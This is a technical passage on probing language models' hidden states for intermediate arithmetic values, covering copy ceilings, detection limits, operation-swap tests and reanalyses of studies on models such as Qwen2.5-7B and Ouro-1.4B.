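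The experiment is stronger evidence that the digit is present in the model's state than that the model uses it. The difference probe needs several versions of the same question, so it can't read the digit from a single new prompt. Subtracting only one other version still gave accuracies of 0.65 to 0.90. But the model processes one prompt at a time, so its later layers, like the standard probe, can't remove the context by subtracting another version. A colour word in an irrelevant sentence left an even clearer trace in Ouro-1.4B, with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. These results show that copying changes the state in a consistent way, but the model may never use that change.

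Merin did not measure this gap for computed values in language models. A value such as 85 might be stronger or weaker than a copied digit at the same token.

### Checks that make a failure informative

A thorough search addresses only the first premise. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained a separate linear probe for every token and layer, each on 10,000 problems with single-digit values. They counted a value as computed only where a probe's accuracy exceeded 90%.

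Merin repeated their set-up in Qwen2.5-7B and later checked the same kind of probe on the two digits the model has to add. At the last prompt token, the probe's accuracy was 0.998 for one digit and 0.59 for the other, although the other digit could be identified from differences between prompts with an accuracy of 1.00. Under the 90% rule, one of the two digits printed in the question would therefore be counted as missing from that state. If an experimenter had tested only the digit with 0.998 accuracy, the probe would have seemed sensitive enough.

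A probe for 85 therefore needs known values as controls, read from the same token and layer with the same training problems. In the shop problem, the last digits of 47, 38 and 26 are natural choices. If the probe can't read them, its failure on 85 is weak evidence that 85 is absent. Even if it can read them, it may still miss 85 if the controls are much stronger. Comparing versions of the problem that differ in one digit gives an estimate of each control's strength. Such comparisons are harder to interpret for 85, since changing the sum means changing one of the inputs.

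When no suitable weak control exists, researchers can test a probe on artificial signals. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) did this with a probe for the answers to multiple-choice questions. The probe was 100% accurate on synthetic states that contained the answer in linear form and near chance on those that did not. It then scored 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on a version compressed to three possible weight values, where chance is 25%. The study concludes that the compressed model had lost most of the information. The comparison with the original supports this, but a perfect score on a clearly planted answer does not show that the probe would detect a faint one.

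A stricter version plants the signal in real states and weakens it step by step:

h′ = h + s · g(k)

Here k is a random digit unrelated to the problem, g(k) is a fixed vector for that digit, and s is the strength. The vectors should resemble a known digit's code in the same state, since an arbitrary direction might have much less noise than the ones the model uses. The experimenter lowers s until the probe can no longer recover k from unfamiliar templates. The detection limit is the lowest strength at which the probe succeeds, and it can be compared with the strength of the known digits' codes. Repeating the test with magnitude and periodic codes gives a separate limit for each form that 85 might take.

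The test set also has to be large enough to reveal partial success. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) applies the usual standard for statistical power, which is at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If a probe for the last digit has a true accuracy of 15%, against 10% for guessing, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 43% of the time with 100 test problems, and about 91% with 400. If the probe still scores at chance on 400 problems, and recovers known digits and planted signals of similar strength at the same token, the last digit of 85 is probably not there in any form the probe can read.

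## Reading a value the model never writes

Suppose a probe returns 85 from a hidden state in the shop problem. The model may have added 47 and 38. But attention also copies the inputs to later tokens, so the state may hold 47 and 38 separately, and the probe may be adding them. How much of the addition a probe can do depends on how the inputs are encoded, the target, and the function the probe applies. For simple encodings, a short calculation gives the answer. The derivations below, which cover the sums, products and digits a probe can compute from the inputs without the model computing them, are original arithmetic, not published results.

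### Sums and products for free

Suppose the state holds both inputs in linear magnitude codes:

h = p · a + q · b + u + e

Here p and q are the directions for 47 and 38. If they are not parallel, some weight vector w satisfies w·p = 1 and w·q = 1, so that

w·h = a + b + w·u + w·e

Apart from the effects of context and noise, this probe returns 85, although no part of the model has added anything. Setting w·q to −1 instead gives the difference, 9. If the state also holds a copy of 26, another choice of weights gives the final answer, 59. The probe can calculate all these results from the copied numbers, so a good score for 85 is no evidence that the model computed it.

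With logarithmic codes, the same weights give a product:

log₂ a + log₂ b = log₂ (a · b)

The base-2 logarithms of 47 and 38 sum to 5.555 + 5.248 = 10.803, which is the base-2 logarithm of their product, 1,786. By adding these logarithms, a probe could therefore return the product of two numbers that the model had no reason to multiply.

The other two combinations are almost free. Take two independent numbers, each spread evenly from 10 to 99, with mean m = 54.5 and variance σ² = 675. If the state holds them in linear codes, the best linear prediction of their product misses only the part that depends on both deviations from the mean, which gives

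R² = 2m² / (2m² + σ²) = 0.90

If the state holds the logarithms, the best linear prediction of the sum has an R² of 0.93, the same as for predicting one number from its own logarithm. A linear probe can therefore get an R² of 0.9 for a sum or a product even if the state holds only copies of the numbers, in either code.

### The digits of a sum

Digit codes make the probe's job harder. Let a and b now be the units digits, 7 and 8, and suppose the state gives every value of each digit a direction of its own. A linear classifier then computes scores of the form

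s_k = F_k(a) + G_k(b)

where F_k and G_k can be any functions of a single digit. The target is the last digit of a + b, and all 100 pairs of digits are equally common.

One classifier of this form uses the scores

s_k = k · (a + b) − k²/2

The classifier gives the highest score to the k closest to a + b, so it is right whenever the digits add up to 9 or less. One pair has a sum of 0, two have a sum of 1, and so on up to ten with a sum of 9, which makes 55 pairs. For larger sums, it always incorrectly outputs 9.

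A better classifier covers the sums from 4 to 13 instead of 0 to 9. It picks the closest of these ten sums and returns its last digit. These sums account for

5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 75

pairs. For 7 + 8 = 15, the closest sum it covers is 13, so it returns 3.

No linear classifier can get more than 75 right. To see why, take any a and b from 0 to 4 and consider the four pairs (a, b), (a + 5, b + 5), (a + 5, b) and (a, b + 5). The sums of the first two pairs end in the same digit, s, and the sums of the last two end in another digit, t. If the classifier is right on the first two pairs, adding up their scores gives

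F_s(a) + F_s(a + 5) + G_s(b) + G_s(b + 5) > F_t(a) + F_t(a + 5) + G_t(b) + G_t(b + 5)

If it is right on the last two, the inequality is reversed, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. The 100 pairs form 25 such groups of four.

Ordinary training doesn't find this classifier. Knowing either digit alone leaves all ten last digits of the sum equally likely. When a logistic regression gives every class a probability of 1/10, no small change to its weights therefore lowers the training loss, and because the loss is convex, those weights minimize it. With balanced pairs, the trained probe stays at chance, even though other weights would give 75% accuracy.

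Least-squares regression onto a circle also gets nothing. Its target is the point

(cos 36°(a + b), sin 36°(a + b))

For a = 7, the ten values of b put this point once at each of the ten places on the circle, which average to the centre. The same is true for every other value of a and for every value of b. When the digits are independent, these averages are the best separate contributions from a and b, so the regression predicts the centre for every pair. Its R² is zero, and a circular probe has no angle to read.

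The tens digit of the sum is much easier for a linear classifier. A linear map can turn the four digits of 47 and 38 into their sum, 10 · (4 + 3) + 7 + 8 = 85. For sums below 100, each tens digit covers one stretch of the number line, such as 80 to 89, so a linear classifier can get every case right with one boundary between each stretch and the next.

| Copies in the state | Target | What a linear probe can reach |
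|---|---|---|
| a and b | a + b | exact |
| a and b | a × b | R² of 0.90 |
| log a and log b | log (a × b) | exact |
| log a and log b | a + b | R² of 0.93 |
| separate digits | tens digit of a + b | all right, for sums below 100 |
| separate digits | units digit of a + b | 75 of 100 pairs, but 10 after ordinary training |
| separate digits | period-10 circle of a + b | R² of 0 |

### The copy ceiling

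Real hidden states don't follow any of these codes exactly, so a designer needs a baseline that doesn't require knowing the code. Merin proposes the copy ceiling, which is the accuracy the same probe reaches when given the inputs' digits instead of the hidden state. Each digit becomes a list of ten entries, with a 1 at the digit's place and 0 everywhere else. Any function of one digit is a weighted sum of these entries. If a state holds only separate copies of the inputs, in whatever code, a linear probe can't extract more from it than from the lists.

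The list for 47 + 38 − 26 has 60 entries, ten for each of its six digits. The designer trains a probe on these lists, using the same problems, labels and training method as for the probe on hidden states. For the tens digit of 85, the ceiling can approach 100%, so reading the 8 is not evidence of what the model computed. For the units digit, the ceiling is 10% if the problems cover all pairs of digits equally. A probe that reads the 5 far more often than that must be using something besides separate copies of the digits.

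This advantage disappears if the training and test problems avoid carries in the units column. Only the 55 digit pairs with sums up to 9 remain, and the first classifier gets all of them right. Ordinary training can find a classifier that does the same, so the ceiling rises towards 100%. A non-linear probe also raises the ceiling this far, because 18 hidden units, one for each step between the possible sums from 0 to 18, are enough to turn the sum of two copied digits into its last digit. With a ceiling that high, even a probe with perfect accuracy can't show that the model added.

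A probe that beats the copy ceiling shows that the state combines the inputs rather than only holding separate copies of them, but it doesn't show that the model computed the sum. A network that mixes 7 and 8 through almost any non-linear function can make their sum, their difference and many other functions of them readable at once.

Merin found that probes could read a value Ouro-1.4B never writes. On bare sums such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a probe at the last token of the prompt read the units digit of the sum with an accuracy of 0.71, against a copy ceiling of 0.10. A second study probed for the sum and the difference, using their remainders after division by 5. Accuracy was 0.37 above the ceiling for the sum and 0.46 above it for the difference, although the model had no use for the difference. The first result is therefore not strong evidence that the model was adding.

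### Running sums at operator tokens

Earlier studies did not include these baselines. *States Hidden in Hidden States*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to read running totals that a model never writes. In 13 + 24 + 41 =, the running total at the second plus sign is 37. Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict such totals from the states at the operator tokens. They avoided the states at the number tokens because those would also represent the numbers being added.

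In one experiment, each total had only ten possible values, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the best accuracy in Qwen-72B, separately for the first ten layers and the later ones:

| Position | Numbers added so far | First ten layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| Third plus sign | 3 | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 4 | 92% | 74% |
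| Fifth plus sign | 5 | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 6 | 75% | 37% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model forms each total from the previous one and loses precision along the way. They also trained a separate probe for each digit of three-digit totals. Accuracy was still high at the second plus sign but fell sharply after it. As depth increased, the units digit became readable first, then the tens, then the hundreds. The product of the three accuracies equalled the accuracy for the whole number. They take this as a sign that the model handles the digits independently.

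These results don't establish that the model did the addition, because the probes could have done it. Most of them had a hidden layer, and even a linear classifier can read a total with only ten possible values if the state encodes the numbers linearly. The decline along the formula fits this explanation too, since a probe that does the addition has to recover more numbers at each step, some from further back.

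Probing at operator tokens does not avoid the copies. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the first number, so that information about it could reach them only through the first plus sign. Qwen-72B lost much of its accuracy but still solved some of the problems, so the state at the plus sign must hold usable information about the first number. This information is a copy, because no addition has taken place by that point. The experiment shows that later tokens can use what operator tokens hold, but not that they use running totals.

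Other prompts told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple". The probes' best accuracy stayed the same in the first ten layers but fell considerably in the later ones. The probes can therefore read the total in early layers equally well whether or not the task requires it, as one would expect if they were adding up copies of the numbers. The fall in later layers is better evidence for a representation that depends on the task, although the model may simply copy fewer numbers forward when the task doesn't require them.

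The last experiment uses sums of four numbers, a + b + c + d. The sum of the last three, b + c + d, became readable before the full total, and Chen and colleagues infer that the model uses it to compute the total. But a model that adds from left to right needs a + b and then a + b + c, not b + c + d. The result could equally come from generic mixing, which makes sums readable whether or not the model needs them.

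### Sub-answers before the reasoning begins

Kudo and colleagues studied when a model computes each step of a short arithmetic problem. A typical problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?, where B = 5 is the sub-answer and A = 6 is the answer. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they trained linear probes to read both values at every token and layer. To stop the probes from memorising sums, they let no calculation, such as 2 + 3, appear in both the training and the test problems. However, a linear probe could still get new sums right by adding two digits that the model had only copied.

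Kudo and colleagues report the best probe accuracy for each value at any position and layer before the written reasoning begins. Accuracy for the sub-answer ranged from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo to 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, and was 50.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy for the answer was 17.8% in five of the nine models, probably because their probes always predicted the most common answer. During the written reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 93% for both values in every model. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute the values as they write.

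Separate copies of the two digits could in principle account for the 50.5% score. Two digits give 55 additions and 55 subtractions with a result from 0 to 9. A linear classifier that treats every problem as an addition gets all the additions right, along with the ten subtractions of 0. That is 65 of the 110 calculations, or 59% if all 110 were equally common. Ordinary training may not find such a classifier, however, and Kudo and colleagues did not measure a copy ceiling.

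Some of Kudo and colleagues' problems include an extra equation, such as C = 4 + 5, that the answer does not need. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes read the needed sub-answer with 47.7% accuracy before the reasoning and the unneeded value with 43.7%. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was slightly higher for the unneeded value, at 64.4% against 62.8%. The closeness of these scores suggests that the probes are reading something common to both equations, such as copies of the digits, generic mixing or a tendency to add any two numbers that appear together. Kudo and colleagues instead treat the low score for C as a sign that models avoid unnecessary work.

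They also had Qwen2.5-7B answer without writing any reasoning, and it was right in 77.8% of cases. Before the model answered, the best probes read the sub-answer with 69.1% accuracy and the answer with 40.8%, both short of the 90% their rule requires. That rule is too strict here because the probes learned to predict the correct answer rather than the model's own. A probe that read the model's own answer perfectly would score only 77.8%, so the rule would count the answer as missing even when the model was about to write it.

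### Swapping the operation

To distinguish addition from generic mixing, Merin changes only the operation. In the shop problem, one version would have the shop receive 38 pens and the other would have it return 38 to the supplier, with a larger starting stock so that the answer stays positive. If the state holds the intermediate value, a + b should be easier to read in the first version and a − b in the second. If it holds only a generic mixture, the wording should make little difference.

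Let D₊ be the advantage of a + b over a − b in the first version, and D₋ the advantage of a − b over a + b in the second. The statistic is

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A fixed preference for differences lowers D₊ and raises D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum. The targets are the remainders of a + b and a − b after division by 5. Last digits would be less suitable because a + b and a − b are always both odd or both even, so a state that held only parity would help a probe predict both last digits.

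Merin first measured each advantage as a difference in probe accuracy above the copy ceiling. This measure failed a test with a known correct result. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step problems by writing out the sub-answer, which it got right 91% of the time. One token before it wrote that value, the difference was only 0.017, below the required 0.05.

At that token, the probes could read the sum, the difference and even four random functions of the two digits with 99% to 100% accuracy. This happens when a state gives every pair of digits its own direction, because a linear probe can then attach any label to any pair. The accuracies for the sum and the difference were both so close to 100% that comparing them gave almost no information.

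The replacement uses variance, which has no such limit. Merin first removes everything that separate copies of the inputs explain, then groups what remains of the states by the value of a + b. The share for a + b is the fraction of the remaining variance that lies between the group averages. The same calculation gives a share for a − b. The result is the ratio I/N, where N is the average share of the value each version needs. The ratio is 1 when the unneeded value has no share and 0 when the operation makes no difference.

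The required ratio, 0.30, comes from simulations. Merin built 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture but no sum or difference. The largest ratio among them was 0.19. The new version then passed two tests with known results. Its ratio was 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B, both one token before the model wrote the value. None of 420 further simulations reached 0.30.

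The new version also has weaknesses. The result was unclear three tokens before Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B wrote the value, so an unclear result doesn't mean that a value is absent. In small transformers trained for the purpose, the test was positive wherever a value was present, including positions from which the model didn't use it. One of 270 simulations in that setting also gave a false positive. At best, the operation swap can show that a value is present, not that the model uses it. Like the difference probe for copied digits, it also needs families of related problems.

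### A faint sum just before the last digit

Merin applied these tests to Ouro-1.4B on word problems of the form a + b − c, which the model answered directly. One begins, "Maya has 30 stickers. Her friend gives her 30 more stickers." Maya then uses 13, so the answer is 47, and the model never needs to write the intermediate sum, 60.

The first two studies had no operation swap. After the tens digit of the answer and just before the last digit, probes read a + b with an accuracy about 0.21 above the copy ceiling. They read it better than a − b on all 24 templates. Before the answer began, their accuracy on a + b was no better than the ceiling. The first study missed its requirement that the sum lead other combinations of the inputs by at least 0.15, because the lead was 0.118. Merin then lowered the requirement to 0.025 for the second study, so that study's success is weaker evidence.

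The third study swapped the operation. A friend either gave Maya stickers or took some away. The accuracy version gave I = 0.157, but simulated mixtures with no sum in them reached 0.14. The version based on variance gives the following shares:

| Version | Share for a + b | Share for a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Friend gives stickers (a + b − c) | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Friend takes stickers (a − b − c) | 0.001 | 0.008 |

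These rounded figures give D₊ = 0.002, D₋ = 0.007 and I = 0.0045. The average share of the needed value is 0.007, so the ratio is about 0.64. Merin reports 0.63, using unrounded figures.

The readable value therefore follows the operation, but the signal makes up less than 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11% to 15% in the tests where a model was about to write the value. Most of I comes from the subtraction version. The tens digit, which the model has already written, depends on whether the units column had a carry or a borrow. Removing the effect of carries and borrows lowers the ratio to 0.57, still above the 0.25 this design requires, but the lead of a + b on the addition problems falls to 0.001, which would no longer be clearly above zero at a 99% confidence level.

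The three studies give no clear evidence that a + b is represented before the answer starts. At the last token of the prompt, where Ouro is about to write the tens digit, the operation swap gave unclear results.

### The answer plus the number subtracted

Even a strong and reliable signal for a + b would leave the order of events open, because the intermediate value has a second definition. In the shop problem,

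85 = 47 + 38 = 59 + 26

A model that computes 47 + 38 − 26 by starting with 38 − 26 never forms 85. But if its state linearly encoded both the answer, 59, and the subtracted number, 26, a linear probe could add them and return 85. A probe for the last digit could likewise get the 5 of 85 by combining 59 and 26, since 9 + 6 ends in 5, just as 7 + 8 does.

The operation swap can't resolve this. If the shop returns 38 pens, the intermediate value is a − b, which is again the answer plus c. In both versions, a mixture of the answer and c contains the intermediate value. Merin therefore concludes that no probe label can distinguish a model that formed a + b first from one that formed the answer and added c back.

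Timing might help if the intermediate value appeared before the answer. In the second study of Ouro-1.4B, the two appeared together, and the figures don't favour either order. After the first pass through the layers, both a + b and the last digit of the answer were 0.16 above their copy ceilings. After the second pass, the last digit was 0.53 above its ceiling and a + b was 0.38 above.

It is better to probe before the model has read c, when the state can't contain the answer. In the shop problem, that is after "receives 38" and before "sells 26". Merin tried the equivalent position, the end of the sentence that gives b, but the operation swap gave an unclear result. Merin estimates that the swap would probably have detected a running total as strong as the later signal.

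But the model may not use that position. When Merin replaced the whole state at every token after b in that sentence with states from another problem, almost no answers changed. Replacing the state at b's token changed the answer to the other problem's in 91% of pairs. Ouro therefore seems to take b directly from b's token to work out the answer, so a missing running total at the end of the sentence would not show that the model never forms one.

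Merin also tested whether Ouro uses the signal for a + b just before the last digit. Replacing that part of the state at the end of each of the first three passes moved the answer in about 4% of pairs. Replacing random directions moved it in 0.3%, and replacing the answer's own directions moved it in 91%. The signal for a + b may therefore have a weak effect on the answer.

### The sub-answers tested again

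The same tests apply to the sub-answers of Kudo and colleagues. Merin repeated their experiment in Qwen2.5-7B and got higher accuracies before the written reasoning, 64% for the sub-answer and 32% for the answer. At every position tested, the probe's score for the combination of the two digits exceeded the copy ceiling by 0.12 to 0.38, so separate copies of the digits alone don't explain the probe's success.

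The operation swap gave unclear results at every position. The states favoured the difference of the two digits in additions as well as subtractions, and only a small part of the pattern changed with the operation. The known value in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern three tokens before the model wrote it, so these results neither confirm nor rule out an early sub-answer.

Merin then looked at problems that the model answers without written reasoning, and asked whether a readable sub-answer affects the answer. The design uses pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. For example:

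| Problem | Sub-answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |

If the model passes the sub-answer along from token to token, copying the later states of the second problem into the first should give 2 + 5 = 7, which is neither problem's answer. When Merin replaced the states at all five positions between the equation for B and the token just before the answer, at every layer, the predicted answer appeared in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differs, such as the final 1 or 2 here, produced it in 88% to 90%. The model therefore doesn't carry the sub-answer by itself through those positions. It seems to take the digits from their own tokens late in the computation.

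At one of the five positions, the last token of the question, the standard probe still read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. The same happened in a small model trained to reason without words. Liang and Pan could read an intermediate value at all six hidden reasoning steps, but restoring the correct states changed the answer only at the early steps.

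This agrees with the main conclusion of Kudo and colleagues about sub-answers, although their probe scores could not have established it. The evidence about the final answer is less clear. In pairs of problems with different answers, replacing the same five states produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the state at the equals sign just before the answer. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore begin to form some answers slightly early. These results come from a single-author preprint, and this part of it covers one model and problems with single-digit values.
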